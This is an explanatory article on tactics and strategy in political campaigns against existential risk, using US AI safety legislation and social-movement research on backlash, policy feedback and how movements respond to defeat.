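# Tactics and strategy in political campaigns against existential risk, and how defeats change them

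## What do tactics, strategy and defeat mean in the politics of existential risk?

Campaigns against existential risk use laws, elections, treaties, lawsuits and protest to try to make human extinction, or another permanent disaster for humanity, less likely. On September 29, 2026, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the US Senate to pass an AI safety bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that fails if any senator objects. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). Nine days later, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported a national poll in which 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast and about eight in ten said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control.

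The bill failed even though most people seemed to want what it was for. The result of a fight is separate from the progress of a cause, which is much harder to judge. A single poll measures opinion on one date, so it cannot show whether support had grown. That month, the lobbying group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations had told Senate leaders of "rising public concern" (ARI, 2026), but lobbyists have an interest in saying so. Poll respondents can also support several goals without having to choose between them. The people who wanted AI under human control were about as likely to want the government to protect jobs, so the poll is little help to a legislator who must choose between the two.

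### Existential risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, sorted risks by how many people they threaten and how badly. A stolen car is personal and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable. He called a risk existential if it is both global and terminal, meaning that a bad outcome would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential." The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential risk in *The Precipice* as "a risk that threatens the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" (quoted in Convergence Analysis, *Are existential risks just about humanity*).

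Both definitions depend mainly on whether the harm is permanent. Bostrom counts a conventional world war, and even a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade, as endurable risks because humanity could eventually recover from them, however terrible they were.

The definition creates unusual political difficulties. Societies learned to handle fires, epidemics and car crashes by trial and error, as Bostrom points out, but nobody can learn that way from an event that ends the species. No event will settle whether a given risk was real, either. Before the first atomic test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk at the time, because people can only act on their best estimate.

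Those estimates vary widely. *Existential Advocacy*, Bliss's 2024 study of the lawyers in this field, cites Ord's guess of a 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe over the next century, including 1 in 10 for AI, 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war. The philosopher William MacAskill suggests the total is likely below 1%. Bliss adds that such figures could be wrong by several orders of magnitude. Legislators can easily dismiss them, and one advocate told Bliss that they tend to ask how anyone can think about this "when we've got so many crocodiles closer to the boat?"

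### Tactics and strategy

The usual distinction between tactics and strategy comes from the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz. He observed that a war usually consists of separate combats, which gives a commander two jobs. In *On War*, he defined tactics as the use of military forces in combat, and strategy as "the use of combats for the object of the war." Sending a column down one bank of a river rather than the other is a strategic decision because it settles where any battle will take place. Taking the ridge instead of the valley road is tactical because it concerns how the troops will fight once they meet the enemy. In an 1809 addition to an earlier work, quoted in Military Strategy Magazine, Clausewitz gave strategy the further task of picking the "intermediate goals" that connect success in battle with the aim of the war.

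In advocacy, volunteers, money, expertise and votes take the place of soldiers, and a contest over one bill, court case or election takes the place of a battle. A tactic is a means that campaigners use in one fight, such as a bill, a march, an advertisement or a lawsuit. A strategy is the plan by which a series of fights should lead to the long-term goal. A group that runs advertisements in a wavering legislator's district has chosen a tactic. A group that decides to win laws in three large states before it asks Congress for anything has chosen a strategy, and the three state laws are its intermediate goals. The arena is the place where campaigners seek a decision, such as a state legislature, Congress, a court, an election or a treaty conference. Choosing the arena is usually a strategic matter.

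Clausewitz allowed for doubtful cases between tactics and strategy, and described the two as "mutually permeating each other in time and space." It can even be hard to say where one fight ends. Warner's request for unanimous consent was over in minutes, but he promised to keep pushing the bill, and a bill that has not passed remains pending until the two-year Congress ends. The day after the request, an observer could call the fight lost or undecided, depending on whether they counted the request or the bill as the fight.

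He also warned against believing that clever manoeuvres have power apart from the combats they lead to. Advocates can make the same mistake. A ten-year plan of coalition meetings and policy papers achieves nothing unless somebody eventually wins a vote or changes an official's mind.

The military comparison breaks down in one important respect. Clausewitz's strategist wants to destroy the enemy's forces, but political opponents still have their votes after a fight, and an advocate may need those votes later. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that around the time Cruz blocked Warner's bill, he was also negotiating over AI legislation with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Republican majority leader John Thune. An advocate who treated Cruz purely as an enemy might lose a vote that the next bill requires.

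### Four combinations of result

A tactical win or loss is the result of one fight, judged by its immediate aim, such as passing a bill. A strategic gain or setback is a rise or fall in the chance of reaching the long-term goal. Either tactical result can occur with either strategic change, so there are four combinations. The examples in the table are invented.

| | Strategic gain | Strategic setback |
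|---|---|---|
| **Tactical win** | A state makes AI developers report accidents, and the reports persuade four more states to pass stricter laws. | Campaigners win a weak national law, and legislators regard the subject as closed for ten years. |
| **Tactical loss** | A bill for pandemic defences fails by three votes, but the hearings convert the chair of the budget committee. | A group spends all its money on a ballot measure against new missiles, loses by thirty points, and friendly politicians stop returning its calls. |

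Campaigners know the tactical result on the day of the vote. The strategic result is a change in the probability of eventual success, which nobody can observe, so any claim about it is an estimate. It also depends on the point of comparison. Suppose a cause has a 10% chance of eventual success if its supporters stay at home, 20% if they campaign for a bill and win, and 12% if they campaign and lose, because they have at least found recruits and allies. If winning and losing are equally likely, the chance on the eve of the vote is 16%. A defeat therefore leaves the cause 2 percentage points better off than if its supporters had stayed at home, but 4 points worse off than on the eve of the vote.

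Then they lose, and the chance drops from 16% the night before to 12%, which is still higher than the 10% it would have been if they had never fought. Both comparisons are correct, and many quarrels about whether a movement "really" lost appear to be about which baseline to use. For someone deciding whether to take up a fight, the relevant comparison is with not fighting. By that measure, a loss can be a gain without implying that winning would have been worse. Winning would sometimes have been worse, but that is a stronger claim and needs its own argument.

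A single result can also alter later fights through policy feedback and counter-mobilisation. Policy feedback is the effect a law has on who is organised, what they want and what can pass next. For example, if a law creates an agency to inspect laboratories, the inspectors have a stake in keeping it. Counter-mobilisation is when opponents organise in response to a movement's actions or successes. A company that had ignored a subject may hire lobbyists once a bill about it passes its first committee.

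### Kinds of defeat

Defeats differ in who said no, how much they reveal about everybody else, and what it would take to reverse them.

A blocked request for unanimous consent reveals very little about how a recorded vote would have gone, because one senator can block it and the other ninety-nine don't have to take a position. Two weeks before Warner's attempt, the Louisiana Republican John Kennedy had tried the same procedure with an AI "kill switch" bill and also failed, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). The rule had therefore stopped sponsors from both parties.

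Campaigners learn more from a veto, because they know who blocked the bill and often have a written statement of the reasons. They also know that the bill won a majority in both chambers. Every US state governor can veto bills, and in most states the legislature can override a veto only with two thirds of the votes in each chamber. Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, in 2024. After a veto, campaigners can rewrite the bill to answer the governor's reasons, wait for another governor, or look for a different arena.

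When a movement's candidate loses an election, the movement has one fewer ally in office and one fewer vote on every later bill. Other politicians may also conclude that taking up the subject is politically risky, even though voters choose for many reasons and the result is an unclear sign of their views on it.

A treaty binds only the states that join it, so a majority cannot outvote those that refuse. This matters more for existential risk than for most subjects. Bliss notes that an existential catastrophe that began in one jurisdiction would destroy humanity in all of them, so a treaty that covers nearly every country could still leave much of the danger in place. But such a treaty might also slow a race or create inspectors whom other states later agree to admit, so campaigners disagree about whether partial treaties are worth the effort.

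A donor or a government can withdraw funding without any public fight. Clausewitz distinguished using an army from raising and feeding it, but admitted that the purpose of fighting must often be to preserve the army. The same applies to a movement's staff, members and savings. A group can lose a vote and keep all of these, but losing its money may leave it unable to contest the next vote.

Repeal takes away something campaigners had already won, and how easily it happens depends on the form of the victory. President Joe Biden's executive order on AI needed no vote in Congress, so the next president could cancel it alone. To repeal a statute, opponents would have had to win votes in both chambers. Donald Trump cancelled the order on returning to office (R Street Institute, *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025*, 2025). His administration also turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for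 AI Standards and Innovation, with more weight on promoting the industry. A quick win that is easy to reverse may therefore be worth less than it first seems.

### The people and institutions involved

Political campaigns against existential risk are older than the term. The campaign against nuclear weapons may be the first social movement to have addressed such a risk, according to EA Forum's *Nuclear disarmament movement*, although its members spoke of nuclear war, the one danger of that size they knew about. A more general movement began among academics in Oxford in the 2000s, and dozens of non-profit organisations followed. Bliss, who interviewed 53 people, found that this movement had entered law and politics only in the couple of years before 2024. Critics thought its growth was drawing attention away from injustices that people suffer now.

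Scientists supply the warnings and much of the credibility. Lobbying groups write bills and talk to legislators, and protest groups try to make the subject hard to ignore. Donors fund both kinds of group, candidates campaign on their demands, and officials decide what a law means in practice. These people define winning differently. A candidate needs to win the next election, while a scientist may care more about still being believed in twenty years. Scholars use the term "radical flank" for members of a movement whose demands or methods are far more extreme than the rest. Their conduct can raise or lower support for the moderates.

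Companies also take part in these campaigns, sometimes in favor of regulating their own industry. In September 2026 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote that the firm was lobbying Congress for mandatory national safety requirements, as IAPP reported. Opponents of regulation mostly dispute the size of the risk or warn of the harm regulation would do. Vice President JD Vance said in early 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry "just as it's taking off", and Trump has resisted a slowdown, arguing that China would gain from it.

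American elections give some of these people unusual leverage. In a party primary, a party's voters choose its candidate for the general election. Turnout is usually low, and in a district that one party always wins, the primary in effect decides who takes the seat. In California, candidates of all parties instead appear on one primary ballot, and the top two go on to the general election. A super PAC (political action committee) is a campaign group that may spend unlimited money on elections but may not coordinate that spending with candidates. A few wealthy donors, whether they support or oppose AI regulation, can therefore pay for a great deal of advertising in a primary where few people vote.

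The last institution is preemption, a federal rule that overrides or forbids state laws on the same matter. Its supporters say that companies cannot sensibly follow fifty sets of rules. In July 2025 they suffered an almost total tactical loss when the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a larger bill (Biometric Update, *US lawmaker advances new AI regulation bill amid battles over oversight*). Biometric Update's *Senator Cruz faces obstacles in bid to preempt state AI standards* reports that Cruz, who had championed the idea, said afterwards that it was "not at all dead".

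Eleven months after the vote, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan put forward a draft that would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). *The Great American AI Act discussion draft* (2026) combines preemption of state laws on the development of AI models with measures that safety advocates had asked for: transparency rules for the most advanced models, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers. If the whole package passed, campaigners would gain national rules but lose the chance to win stricter state rules on model development for three years. The organisations that signed the September letter with ARI had already rejected such a bargain. They asked for a federal floor, a minimum that every state may exceed, and told the Senate not to give up strong state laws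 for weaker federal standards.

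## When does winning a fight set back the larger goal, and when does losing one help?

The groups that refused to trade state AI laws for weaker national ones were betting that some wins are worse than none. Sociologists, lawyers and political scientists have studied such wins for decades, along with defeats that seem to have helped the losers. Nearly all their cases come from civil rights, abortion, health care and elections, so applying their findings to existential risk means arguing by analogy.

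### Two campus campaigns that beat their targets

The sociologists Useem and Goldstone (2021) separate "victory" from "success". A movement wins a victory when it changes the policy, behaviour or personnel of its target. It achieves success only when it also shifts the wider "social movement field", meaning the allies, opponents, officials, donors and members of the public who can affect the outcome. They think a victory lasts if enough of these people come to accept both the new policy and how the movement won it. Otherwise, people whom the movement ignored can undo the victory or set its supporters back elsewhere.

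Researchers compared two student campaigns against racism that came to a head in late 2015. One was at Yale, where students wanted the university to rename Calhoun College, which honoured a vice-president who had championed slavery, and to remove the couple in charge of another residential college. Yale's leaders refused to remove the couple, who later chose to step down, and in April 2016 the president announced that Calhoun's name would stay. About 400 faculty members signed a letter of protest. The president then asked one committee to write rules for renaming any building and a second to apply them to Calhoun. The second committee unanimously recommended a change, and in February 2017 Yale renamed the college after the computer scientist Grace Hopper. Alumni who might have resented the university for giving in to protesters could read the principles behind the decision.

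Students at the University of Missouri's main campus won faster. The university's president, Tim Wolfe, ignored them for weeks, then had a meeting with some of them that went badly. A graduate student began a hunger strike, and the football team refused to play until Wolfe left. Missing a single game would have cost the university $1 million. In November 2015 Wolfe and the campus chancellor both resigned, and the governing board promised a diversity officer, compulsory training and help for people who had suffered discrimination.

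Many state legislators saw the resignations as capitulation. State funding for the university grew by 11% between 2012 and 2016, then fell by almost 20% by 2018. The number of new students dropped by about a third in two years, and the number of new Black students by 41%. At Yale, the number of Black first-year students rose by 27% in the two years after its protests.

Two cases cannot show that the students' tactics caused the difference. Yale is a rich private university in a liberal state, while Missouri depends on tuition fees and on a legislature that had quarrelled with it long before 2015. Useem and Goldstone acknowledge this but count it in favour of their theory, because a hostile legislature is part of the field that a movement ought to consider. That is sensible advice for campaigners, but it makes the theory hard to test, since one can blame almost any later setback on somebody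 in the field. Members of Yale's board also met the students, while Missouri's president and chancellor were feuding with each other, so the different outcomes may owe as much to how the universities handled the protests as to how the students conducted them.

### How a win can do damage

A new law may set off counter-mobilisation by giving its opponents something definite to lose. Patashnik (2023), in *Countermobilization*, argues that policies provoke a backlash when they impose losses, overreach or challenge arrangements that people value. For *Backlash Politics in America's Disunited and Polarized State* (2022), he examined 1,932 New York Times articles from 1960 to 2019 that used the word "backlash" about domestic policy. The number peaked at 171 in 1964, but 2016 and 2017 each had about 100. The articles were mostly about civil rights in the 1960s, whereas by the 2010s many concerned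 health care, trade and immigration. The count is a rough guide to backlash, since it partly reflects how popular the word was with journalists.

A big win may also make supporters complacent while rousing their opponents. Depoorter (2013), in *The Upside of Losing*, calls this a "sleeper effect" and gives the example of Roe v. Wade, the 1973 Supreme Court decision that established a right to abortion. While supporters felt secure, opponents gradually won bans on late-term abortions and rules requiring notice. The Court overturned Roe in 2022.

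Other scholars think people make too much of backlash. Keck (2009), in *Beyond Backlash*, found that the court victories of the lesbian, gay, bisexual and transgender (LGBT) rights movement did provoke conservative organising, but that this was neither their only effect nor the most prominent one. A writer in The American Prospect goes further and calls it a "myth" that victories in court provoke uniquely damaging opposition. To show that a win did more harm than good, one therefore has to weigh the backlash against what the win achieved, and ask whether the opponents would have organised anyway.

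A weak law can set back the larger goal even when nobody opposes it. Legislators who have passed something can tell voters that the problem is being handled, while journalists move on and donors look for a cause that still seems urgent. Enforcement may then fall short of what campaigners thought they had won. Cummings (2018) found that recent legal campaigns often brought real change alongside weak implementation, counter-mobilisation and dissent within the movement. Useem and Goldstone give the example of the 1960s civil rights laws, where officials and judges enforced the voting laws vigorously but were much laxer about those on housing discrimination. Campaigners disagree about whether weak AI laws reduce pressure for stronger ones in this way. The claim is difficult to prove in any field, because the stronger law might never have passed anyway.

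Concessions can outlast the wins they secured. Herman (2021), in *Winning the Battle, Winning the War*, warns that litigants who compromise on legal reasoning to attract allies may make similar cases harder to win later. Campaigners would face a similar risk in Congress if they accepted federal preemption of state laws in exchange for national audits. If the audits turned out to be weak, campaigners would have to go back to Congress, where their opponents would already have what they wanted and little reason to bargain. An expiry date on preemption would limit the harm, provided that Congress did not renew preemption.

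A win can also leave a campaign with less support for its next fight. Campaigners cannot ask a legislator to cast a risky vote every year, and volunteers who believed that one bill would settle the matter may not return for the next. Han, Campbell and McKenna argue in *Civic Feedbacks* that the way an organisation involves people in collective action shapes its later position and the options open to its leaders. Two groups could therefore win the same vote and have very different prospects afterwards. Elections can also drain a movement, and a New York primary in 2026 may be an example of a win in which the winners used up more than they gained.

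### How a win can build on itself

Until recently, students of policy feedback mostly emphasised its helpful side. Patashnik's *Limiting Policy Backlash* starts from the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider's 1935 line that "new policies create a new politics". American programmes such as Social Security pensions changed what their recipients wanted from politics and how well they could organise to get it. Conservatives made no effort to repeal Medicare, the health insurance programme for older people, after Congress created it. The Affordable Care Act of 2010, by contrast, faced ten years of attacks. Patashnik suggests that the optimistic research reflected a period when the parties were less polarised and politicians who lost a vote were readier to accept the result.

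Policy feedback can also weaken the other side. In *Policy Feedback as Political Weapon*, Hertel-Fernandez studied state laws that conservative networks promoted against public-sector unions. The laws led to large and lasting falls in union membership and revenue, and public employees became less active in politics.

Laws against existential risk have no obvious group of defenders like pensioners, because nobody receives a monthly payment when a catastrophe is averted. The people most likely to defend such a law, apart from its inspectors, are probably auditors and companies that have already paid to comply and want their competitors to pay too. This base is narrower than the one older voters gave Medicare, and campaigners may need to build it deliberately.

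Wins in court can set precedents, which later judges must follow or at least address, but settlements usually don't. A company that expects many similar lawsuits can settle with the plaintiffs who are likely to win and fight the rest, so the published rulings tend to favor it even though many plaintiffs got what they asked for. A state law can serve as a looser kind of precedent, because legislators elsewhere can copy its text and, once it is in force, point out that the disaster its opponents predicted did not happen. Winning also earns credibility, since donors and politicians prefer to back people who seem able to get results.

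Advocates may still hope that a modest law will be the first of several. *A Model of Cause Lawyering* (Baker and Biglaiser, 2014) presents a mathematical model of lawyers who seek social change and must decide how far to ask a court to move the law at one time. In the model, more intense advocates prefer a series of small steps, but a supreme court is more likely to lay down restrictive doctrine when it faces them. If legislators behave similarly, opponents who see a plan to tighten a law in stages have a reason to resist the first stage, or to demand preemption in return for accepting it.

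The history of gay rights in the United States fits the step-by-step pattern. Useem and Goldstone describe decades of moderate gains, during which American opinion on same-sex marriage moved from 57% opposed and 35% in favor in 2001 to 62% in favor and 32% opposed in 2017. It is hard to tell how much the early wins changed opinion and how much changing opinion produced the wins.

Campaigners may expect a modest law either to reduce demand for a better one or to make a better one easier to pass. The result probably depends more on the law's details than on its overall strength. A requirement to report accidents gives campaigners new evidence every year, and an agency with power to update its rules can tighten them without a new vote. A law that announces principles, creates no agency and forbids the states to act provides neither new evidence nor a way to tighten the rules without another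 vote.

### How a loss can help

The law professor Douglas NeJaime argues that a defeat in court can help a movement. It can anger supporters, strengthen their resolve and bring in money. It also lets advocates tell legislators and voters outside the movement that they must act because the courts have refused to. The main example in his 2011 Balkinization post *Winning Through Losing* is Bowers v. Hardwick, the 1986 case in which the Supreme Court upheld Georgia's law against sodomy. Advocates turned to the states, where at least 21 new organisations formed before the Court reversed itself in Lawrence v. Texas in 2003. Eleven states decriminalised sodomy after Bowers, eight of them through their own courts.

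Those numbers show that the movement grew after the loss, but not that the loss caused the growth. The AIDS epidemic was pushing many gay people into public life in the same years, and new organisations would surely have formed even if the Court had ruled the other way in Bowers.

NeJaime has since complained that some readers treat his argument as proof that litigation always helps, win or lose. In *Before Losing* (2025), he asks advocates to consider three things before they sue: what an adverse ruling would do to the law, whether legislators or executives would be willing to counter it, and how the public and the movement would interpret the defeat. He applies these to United States v. Skrmetti, in which the Supreme Court upheld Tennessee's ban on gender-affirming care for minors 6–3. A federal appeals court soon used the same reasoning to let a Georgia county exclude transgender surgery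 from its employees' health insurance. Republicans controlled Tennessee's government and Washington, and many of them wanted more such laws. Three leading contenders for the next Democratic presidential nomination said they would issue no statement on the ruling. The labour scholars Catherine Fisk and Diana Reddy call this kind of result "losing through losing".

The legal scholar Catherine Albiston, whom NeJaime quotes, thinks losses are more likely to help when different parties control the courts and the legislature. For example, after the Supreme Court rejected an equal-pay claim, President Barack Obama and a Democratic Congress reversed the result with the Lilly Ledbetter Fair Pay Act.

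Depoorter describes a loss that helped its cause but may still have been worse than a win. In Kelo, a property case, the Supreme Court allowed a city to take people's homes for economic development. The plaintiff was a sympathetic grandmother, and the public outcry led many states to restrict such takings. He suggests that the Institute for Justice, which supported the lawsuit, might still have preferred to win, because a constitutional limit could have been more effective than a patchwork of state rules. The chance of a useful defeat makes a lawsuit less risky to bring, but it doesn't justify trying to lose.

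Advocates can sometimes limit the damage from a defeat by choosing the ground on which they might lose. *Controlling Our Losses*, a post on the legal blog Take Care, discusses a California law on the diversity of company boards. Losing on one legal theory might hinder some later state rules on companies, while losing on another could make it much harder for any state to remedy sexism. Legislative defeats are usually safer in this respect, because a failed bill sets no precedent and its sponsor can introduce the same text the following year, although the campaign may have spent money and goodwill it cannot replace.

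### Losers whose ideas later won

Jeffrey Tulis and Nicole Mellow make a bolder claim in *Legacies of Losing in American Politics* (2018). They argue that three of the heaviest defeats in American history eventually led to success, and that the features which caused each loss also caused the later recovery. Tushnet, in *Review of Legacies of Losing in American Politics*, sets out how this worked in each case:

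- The Anti-Federalists failed to stop the ratification of the Constitution, which they said would create an overpowering national government. Its supporters replied with reassurances, and later opponents of national power quoted those reassurances as the Constitution's true meaning.
- President Andrew Johnson lost his fight with Congress over how to rebuild the South after the Civil War. He refused to compromise and obstructed Congress where he could, and his arguments for states' rights served defenders of white supremacy long afterwards.
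- Barry Goldwater lost the 1964 presidential election by a huge margin. He would not soften his conservatism to win votes, but his supporters built organisations outside the Republican Party that outlived his campaign.

The obvious objection is that Tulis and Mellow picked losers who later won. To find out whether defeat helps, one would have to list everyone who lost badly and count how many recovered. Sidney Milkis, in Ellis, Milkis and colleagues' *Book Review Forum* (2019), names three champions of strong national government who also lost badly but are not among Tulis and Mellow's cases: Theodore Roosevelt in 1912, Robert La Follette in 1924 and George McGovern in 1972.

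Richard Ellis, in the same forum, asks whether the three losers won because they had lost. In his view, Americans are habitually suspicious of central government, so ideas hostile to it would have returned anyway, and the Anti-Federalists and Johnson would have done better by winning. He finds Goldwater the most convincing case of a defeat that helped, because a President Goldwater would have prevented the welfare programmes of the 1960s, and with them the conservative reaction that later helped elect Ronald Reagan. Tushnet suggests the lasting power of white racism as another explanation for all three recoveries.

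Tulis and Mellow answer that Johnson and Goldwater could have won only by giving up much of what they stood for, so a conventional win would have defeated their own policies. They concede that the Anti-Federalists would have been better off winning. Their reply compares a principled loss with a compromised win, which is often the choice campaigners face, but it gives no reason to prefer losing to an outright win. Ellis worries that activists will read the book as permission to be rigid. Three selected cases are also weak evidence for a strategy of losing on principle.

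### A simple model

A short formula can combine these possibilities. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented. Let p be the chance of winning a fight, w the direct value of a win, and G the value of reaching the long-term goal. Let qW be the chance of reaching that goal after a win, qL the chance after a loss, and q0 the chance if campaigners stay out. The fight is worth its cost if

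p·w + G[p·qW + (1 − p)·qL − q0] > cost.

The first term is the direct benefit of winning, such as the accidents that a new safety rule immediately prevents. The bracket is the average change in the chance of reaching the long-term goal, compared with not fighting. Depoorter uses the same baseline for lawsuits. Suppose p is 0.3 and q0 is 0.20.

| What the fight is like | qW | qL | Bracket |
|---|---|---|---|
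| A win helps and a loss hurts slightly | 0.25 | 0.18 | +0.001 |
| A win helps and so does a loss | 0.25 | 0.22 | +0.029 |
| A win hurts and a loss helps | 0.12 | 0.22 | −0.010 |

In the top row, the movement loses some money and credibility if an ordinary bill is defeated. The strategic benefit of fighting for the bill is a tenth of a percentage point, so whether the fight is worthwhile depends almost entirely on its direct value. In the middle row, a defeat brings recruits and allies, as NeJaime thinks Bowers did. Raising qL by four points adds 2.8 points to the bracket, because these campaigners lose seven times out of ten. A change in the movement's position after a defeat therefore matters more than twice as much as an equal change after a win.

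The bottom row could represent a weak law that closes the subject for years. Here a better chance of winning makes matters worse, because raising p to 0.6 lowers the bracket to −0.040. Campaigners should then change the bill or stay out of the fight. With p at 0.3, the fight is a mistake, even if it takes no resources, when the long-term goal is worth more than 30 times the direct value of the win. Many people who work on existential risk would put the ratio far higher.

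They would therefore rely on the quantities that are hardest to know. Campaigners can estimate their costs fairly well, and they can estimate p roughly from vote counts and the fate of similar bills. They can partly measure w once a law is in force. G depends on moral judgements about how much humanity's future is worth. Nobody can measure qW, qL or q0 well, because each fight ends only one way and the long-term result may take decades to appear. Changing qL in the top row from 0.18 to 0.178 is enough to turn the bracket negative, and no forecaster can tell those two numbers apart.

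The chance of success without a fight, q0, is easy to misjudge because opponents can still act if the movement stays out. If they would pass a preemption bill in that case, q0 might be 0.15 rather than 0.20. The bracket in the bottom row would then rise to +0.040, and the fight would be worth having on strategic grounds, even though winning it would still leave the movement worse off than losing it.

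## What do movements usually do after a defeat?

After a defeat, a movement can change its tactics, take its cause to another arena, split, shrink or carry on as before. Its response partly determines how much the defeat harms it. Most long campaigns will face this choice, because failure is common. *The collapse of a social movement* (Voss, 1996) cites William Gamson's study of American movements, in which more than half of a representative sample of organisations failed partly or completely. Voss adds that scholars prefer to study how movements begin, so their theories of decline are much weaker.

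### Carrying on as before

Campaigners tend to repeat the tactics they already know, which sociologists call their repertoire. Taylor and Van Dyke (2004), in *Get up, Stand up*, describe repertoires as narrow and fairly predictable, partly because groups borrow tactics from each other instead of inventing them. When some American students built shacks on campus to protest against apartheid, students at other universities copied them because the shacks had attracted journalists. A tactic can therefore spread widely because it gets press coverage, before anyone knows whether it changes policy.

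King and Cornwall (2005), in *Specialists and Generalists*, looked for signs of learning in the state campaigns for woman suffrage between 1866 and 1918. They distinguished insider tactics, such as lobbying, from outsider tactics, such as marches, and called a movement that combined them a generalist. A state movement could keep its existing methods, adapt in response to experience, or copy outsider tactics from elsewhere. King and Cornwall found all three, but activists adapted after major defeats and otherwise kept to the methods they knew.

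Ordinary setbacks may therefore change very little, and persistence is not always a mistake. If a bill has a 30% chance of passing each year, independent of earlier results, its sponsors have an 83% chance of passing it within five years without changing anything. Likewise, some campaigners who lose, switch tactics and then win would have won without switching.

### The first suffrage parades

The best-known statistical study of defeat and new tactics also concerns woman suffrage. For most of the nineteenth century, American suffragists met in small groups and lobbied politicians discreetly. Colorado, Utah and Idaho gave women the vote in the 1890s, but then the movement stalled. In the early 1900s suffragists began to speak outdoors, and in 1908 they held their first mass parade, in California. This was bold when many people thought politics was no place for women.

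In *Out of the Parlors and into the Streets*, McCammon (2003) asked why suffragists in some states took up parades sooner than in others. She recorded the first parade in each of 44 states, starting in 1905, and tested 19 possible explanations. Some concerned the movement itself, such as its structure and money. Others concerned politics and society, including how evenly the parties were balanced and how many women had entered the professions. The rest concerned imitation, for example of parades in a neighbouring state.

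McCammon expected frustrated members to experiment once their usual methods had failed, whereas much earlier research had suggested that movements try new tactics when a political opening makes success look more likely. As she expected, political defeats were associated with the adoption of parades, while close party competition and strong third parties had no significant effect. Being well organised was not enough on its own, but parades were also more likely where the movement contained several kinds of organisation, where state associations were decentralised, where members were in open conflict and where they were raising funds.

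Parades in neighbouring states and visits by British suffragettes, who had marched at home, made no significant difference to whether suffragists in a state took up parades, but the influence of the national suffrage association did. In many states no notable run of open-air speeches came before a parade, so suffragists seem to have taken up the tactic quite suddenly.

These results do not establish that defeat caused the parades. Suffragists could lose a major vote only where they were strong enough to force one, and a strong movement might have started marching anyway. Forty-four states is also a small number for testing 19 explanations, even with several years of data from each. McCammon's final model included only the variables that had already proved significant, which tends to make them look more reliable than they are.

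Nor does the study show that parades helped women win the vote. Two years earlier, McCammon, Campbell and two other sociologists had examined suffragists' victories in the 29 states where women won significant voting rights before the Nineteenth Amendment extended the vote to women nationally. *How Movements Win* found that changes in women's position in society helped bring those victories about. Defeat may push a movement to experiment, but its chance of winning depends more on conditions it does not control.

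If McCammon is right, a movement with rival organisations and some open disagreement is more likely to try something new, so leaders who demand unity after a defeat may be discouraging new tactics. But she measured only whether suffragists held a parade, and rivalry can also make a movement lose members and money.

### Albany, Birmingham and opponents who adapt

Opponents also learn to counter a movement's tactics. McAdam (1983), in *Tactical Innovation and the Pace of Insurgency*, studied the contest between the American civil rights movement and southern segregationists from 1955 to 1970. Black southerners had little power inside political institutions, so they needed forms of protest that would make up for it. A new tactic gave them more bargaining power, but only until their opponents learned to counter it.

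In late 1961, local activists in Albany, Georgia, began a campaign against segregation throughout the city, and Martin Luther King Jr. soon joined them. They hoped to fill the jails until the authorities gave way. But the police chief, Laurie Pritchett, was an unusually adaptable opponent. After studying King's methods, he told his officers to avoid violence in public and arranged for jails in nearby counties to take the prisoners. Hundreds of people were jailed, but the arrests neither overwhelmed the city nor produced the shocking photographs that might have forced the federal government to act. King left in August 1962, having achieved almost nothing.

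The following April, King's organisation joined a campaign in Birmingham, Alabama, that focused on segregation in the downtown stores. The city's public safety commissioner, Eugene "Bull" Connor, eventually turned dogs and fire hoses on young marchers in front of the national press. In May the merchants agreed to desegregate their lunch counters and fitting rooms and to hire more Black workers.

Historians disagree about how much the Birmingham organisers learned from Albany. King wrote in *Why We Can't Wait* that they had spent many hours going over the mistakes made in Albany. He thought that campaign should have attacked one part of segregation rather than segregation in general, and the focus on Birmingham's stores fits that conclusion. Other accounts give more credit to people in Birmingham. Students there had organised a boycott of downtown stores in the spring of 1962, before King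 left Albany, and the local minister Fred Shuttlesworth had been fighting Connor for years. The mass marches by schoolchildren, which did most to bring on the crisis, began a month into the campaign, when organisers were running short of adults willing to go to jail. Some veterans of Albany reject the word "defeat", because local people went on organising after King left.

King probably did change targets because of what he learned in Albany, but that explains only part of the result in Birmingham. Connor could have copied Pritchett and chose not to. If he had, the same plan might have ended in another quiet round of arrests, and historians might now say that King had failed to learn from Albany.

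### Moving elsewhere, splitting and shrinking

Some defeated movements keep their goal but pursue it in a different arena, as gay rights advocates did when they turned to the states after Bowers. Climate campaigners made a similar move after the 2009 United Nations summit in Copenhagen, which they had called the last chance to save the planet. When governments failed to reach the agreement campaigners wanted, the international movement fell apart and activists went back to local and national work.

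De Moor and Wahlström (2019), in *Narrating political opportunities*, studied how campaigners regrouped for the 2015 summit in Paris, observing dozens of days of planning meetings and carrying out 31 interviews. Organisers who remembered the Copenhagen summit as a defeat wanted a new strategy, while those who remembered it as a success preferred to continue. They were all judging the same summit, so different events cannot explain their disagreement. However, the research began five years after Copenhagen, so their memories may have shifted partly to fit what they already wanted to do.

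The defeat also became a poor guide in some respects. "Copenhagen" became shorthand for why campaigners should not count on the negotiators, and it was hard to question because everyone seemed to agree on what it meant. De Moor and Wahlström found that campaigners who relied on this story tended to overlook openings that had appeared since 2009. A movement can therefore adapt to one defeat and still be badly prepared for its next campaign.

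A narrow loss can split a coalition. In 1886 the federation of unions in Newark, New Jersey, put up two labour candidates after very little preparation. One missed a seat in the state assembly by six votes, and the other came third for Congress with 16% of the vote. The results were respectable, but according to Voss's *Disposition Is Not Action* (1992), they set off bitter arguments about whether unions should take part in politics, and three craft unions left the federation.

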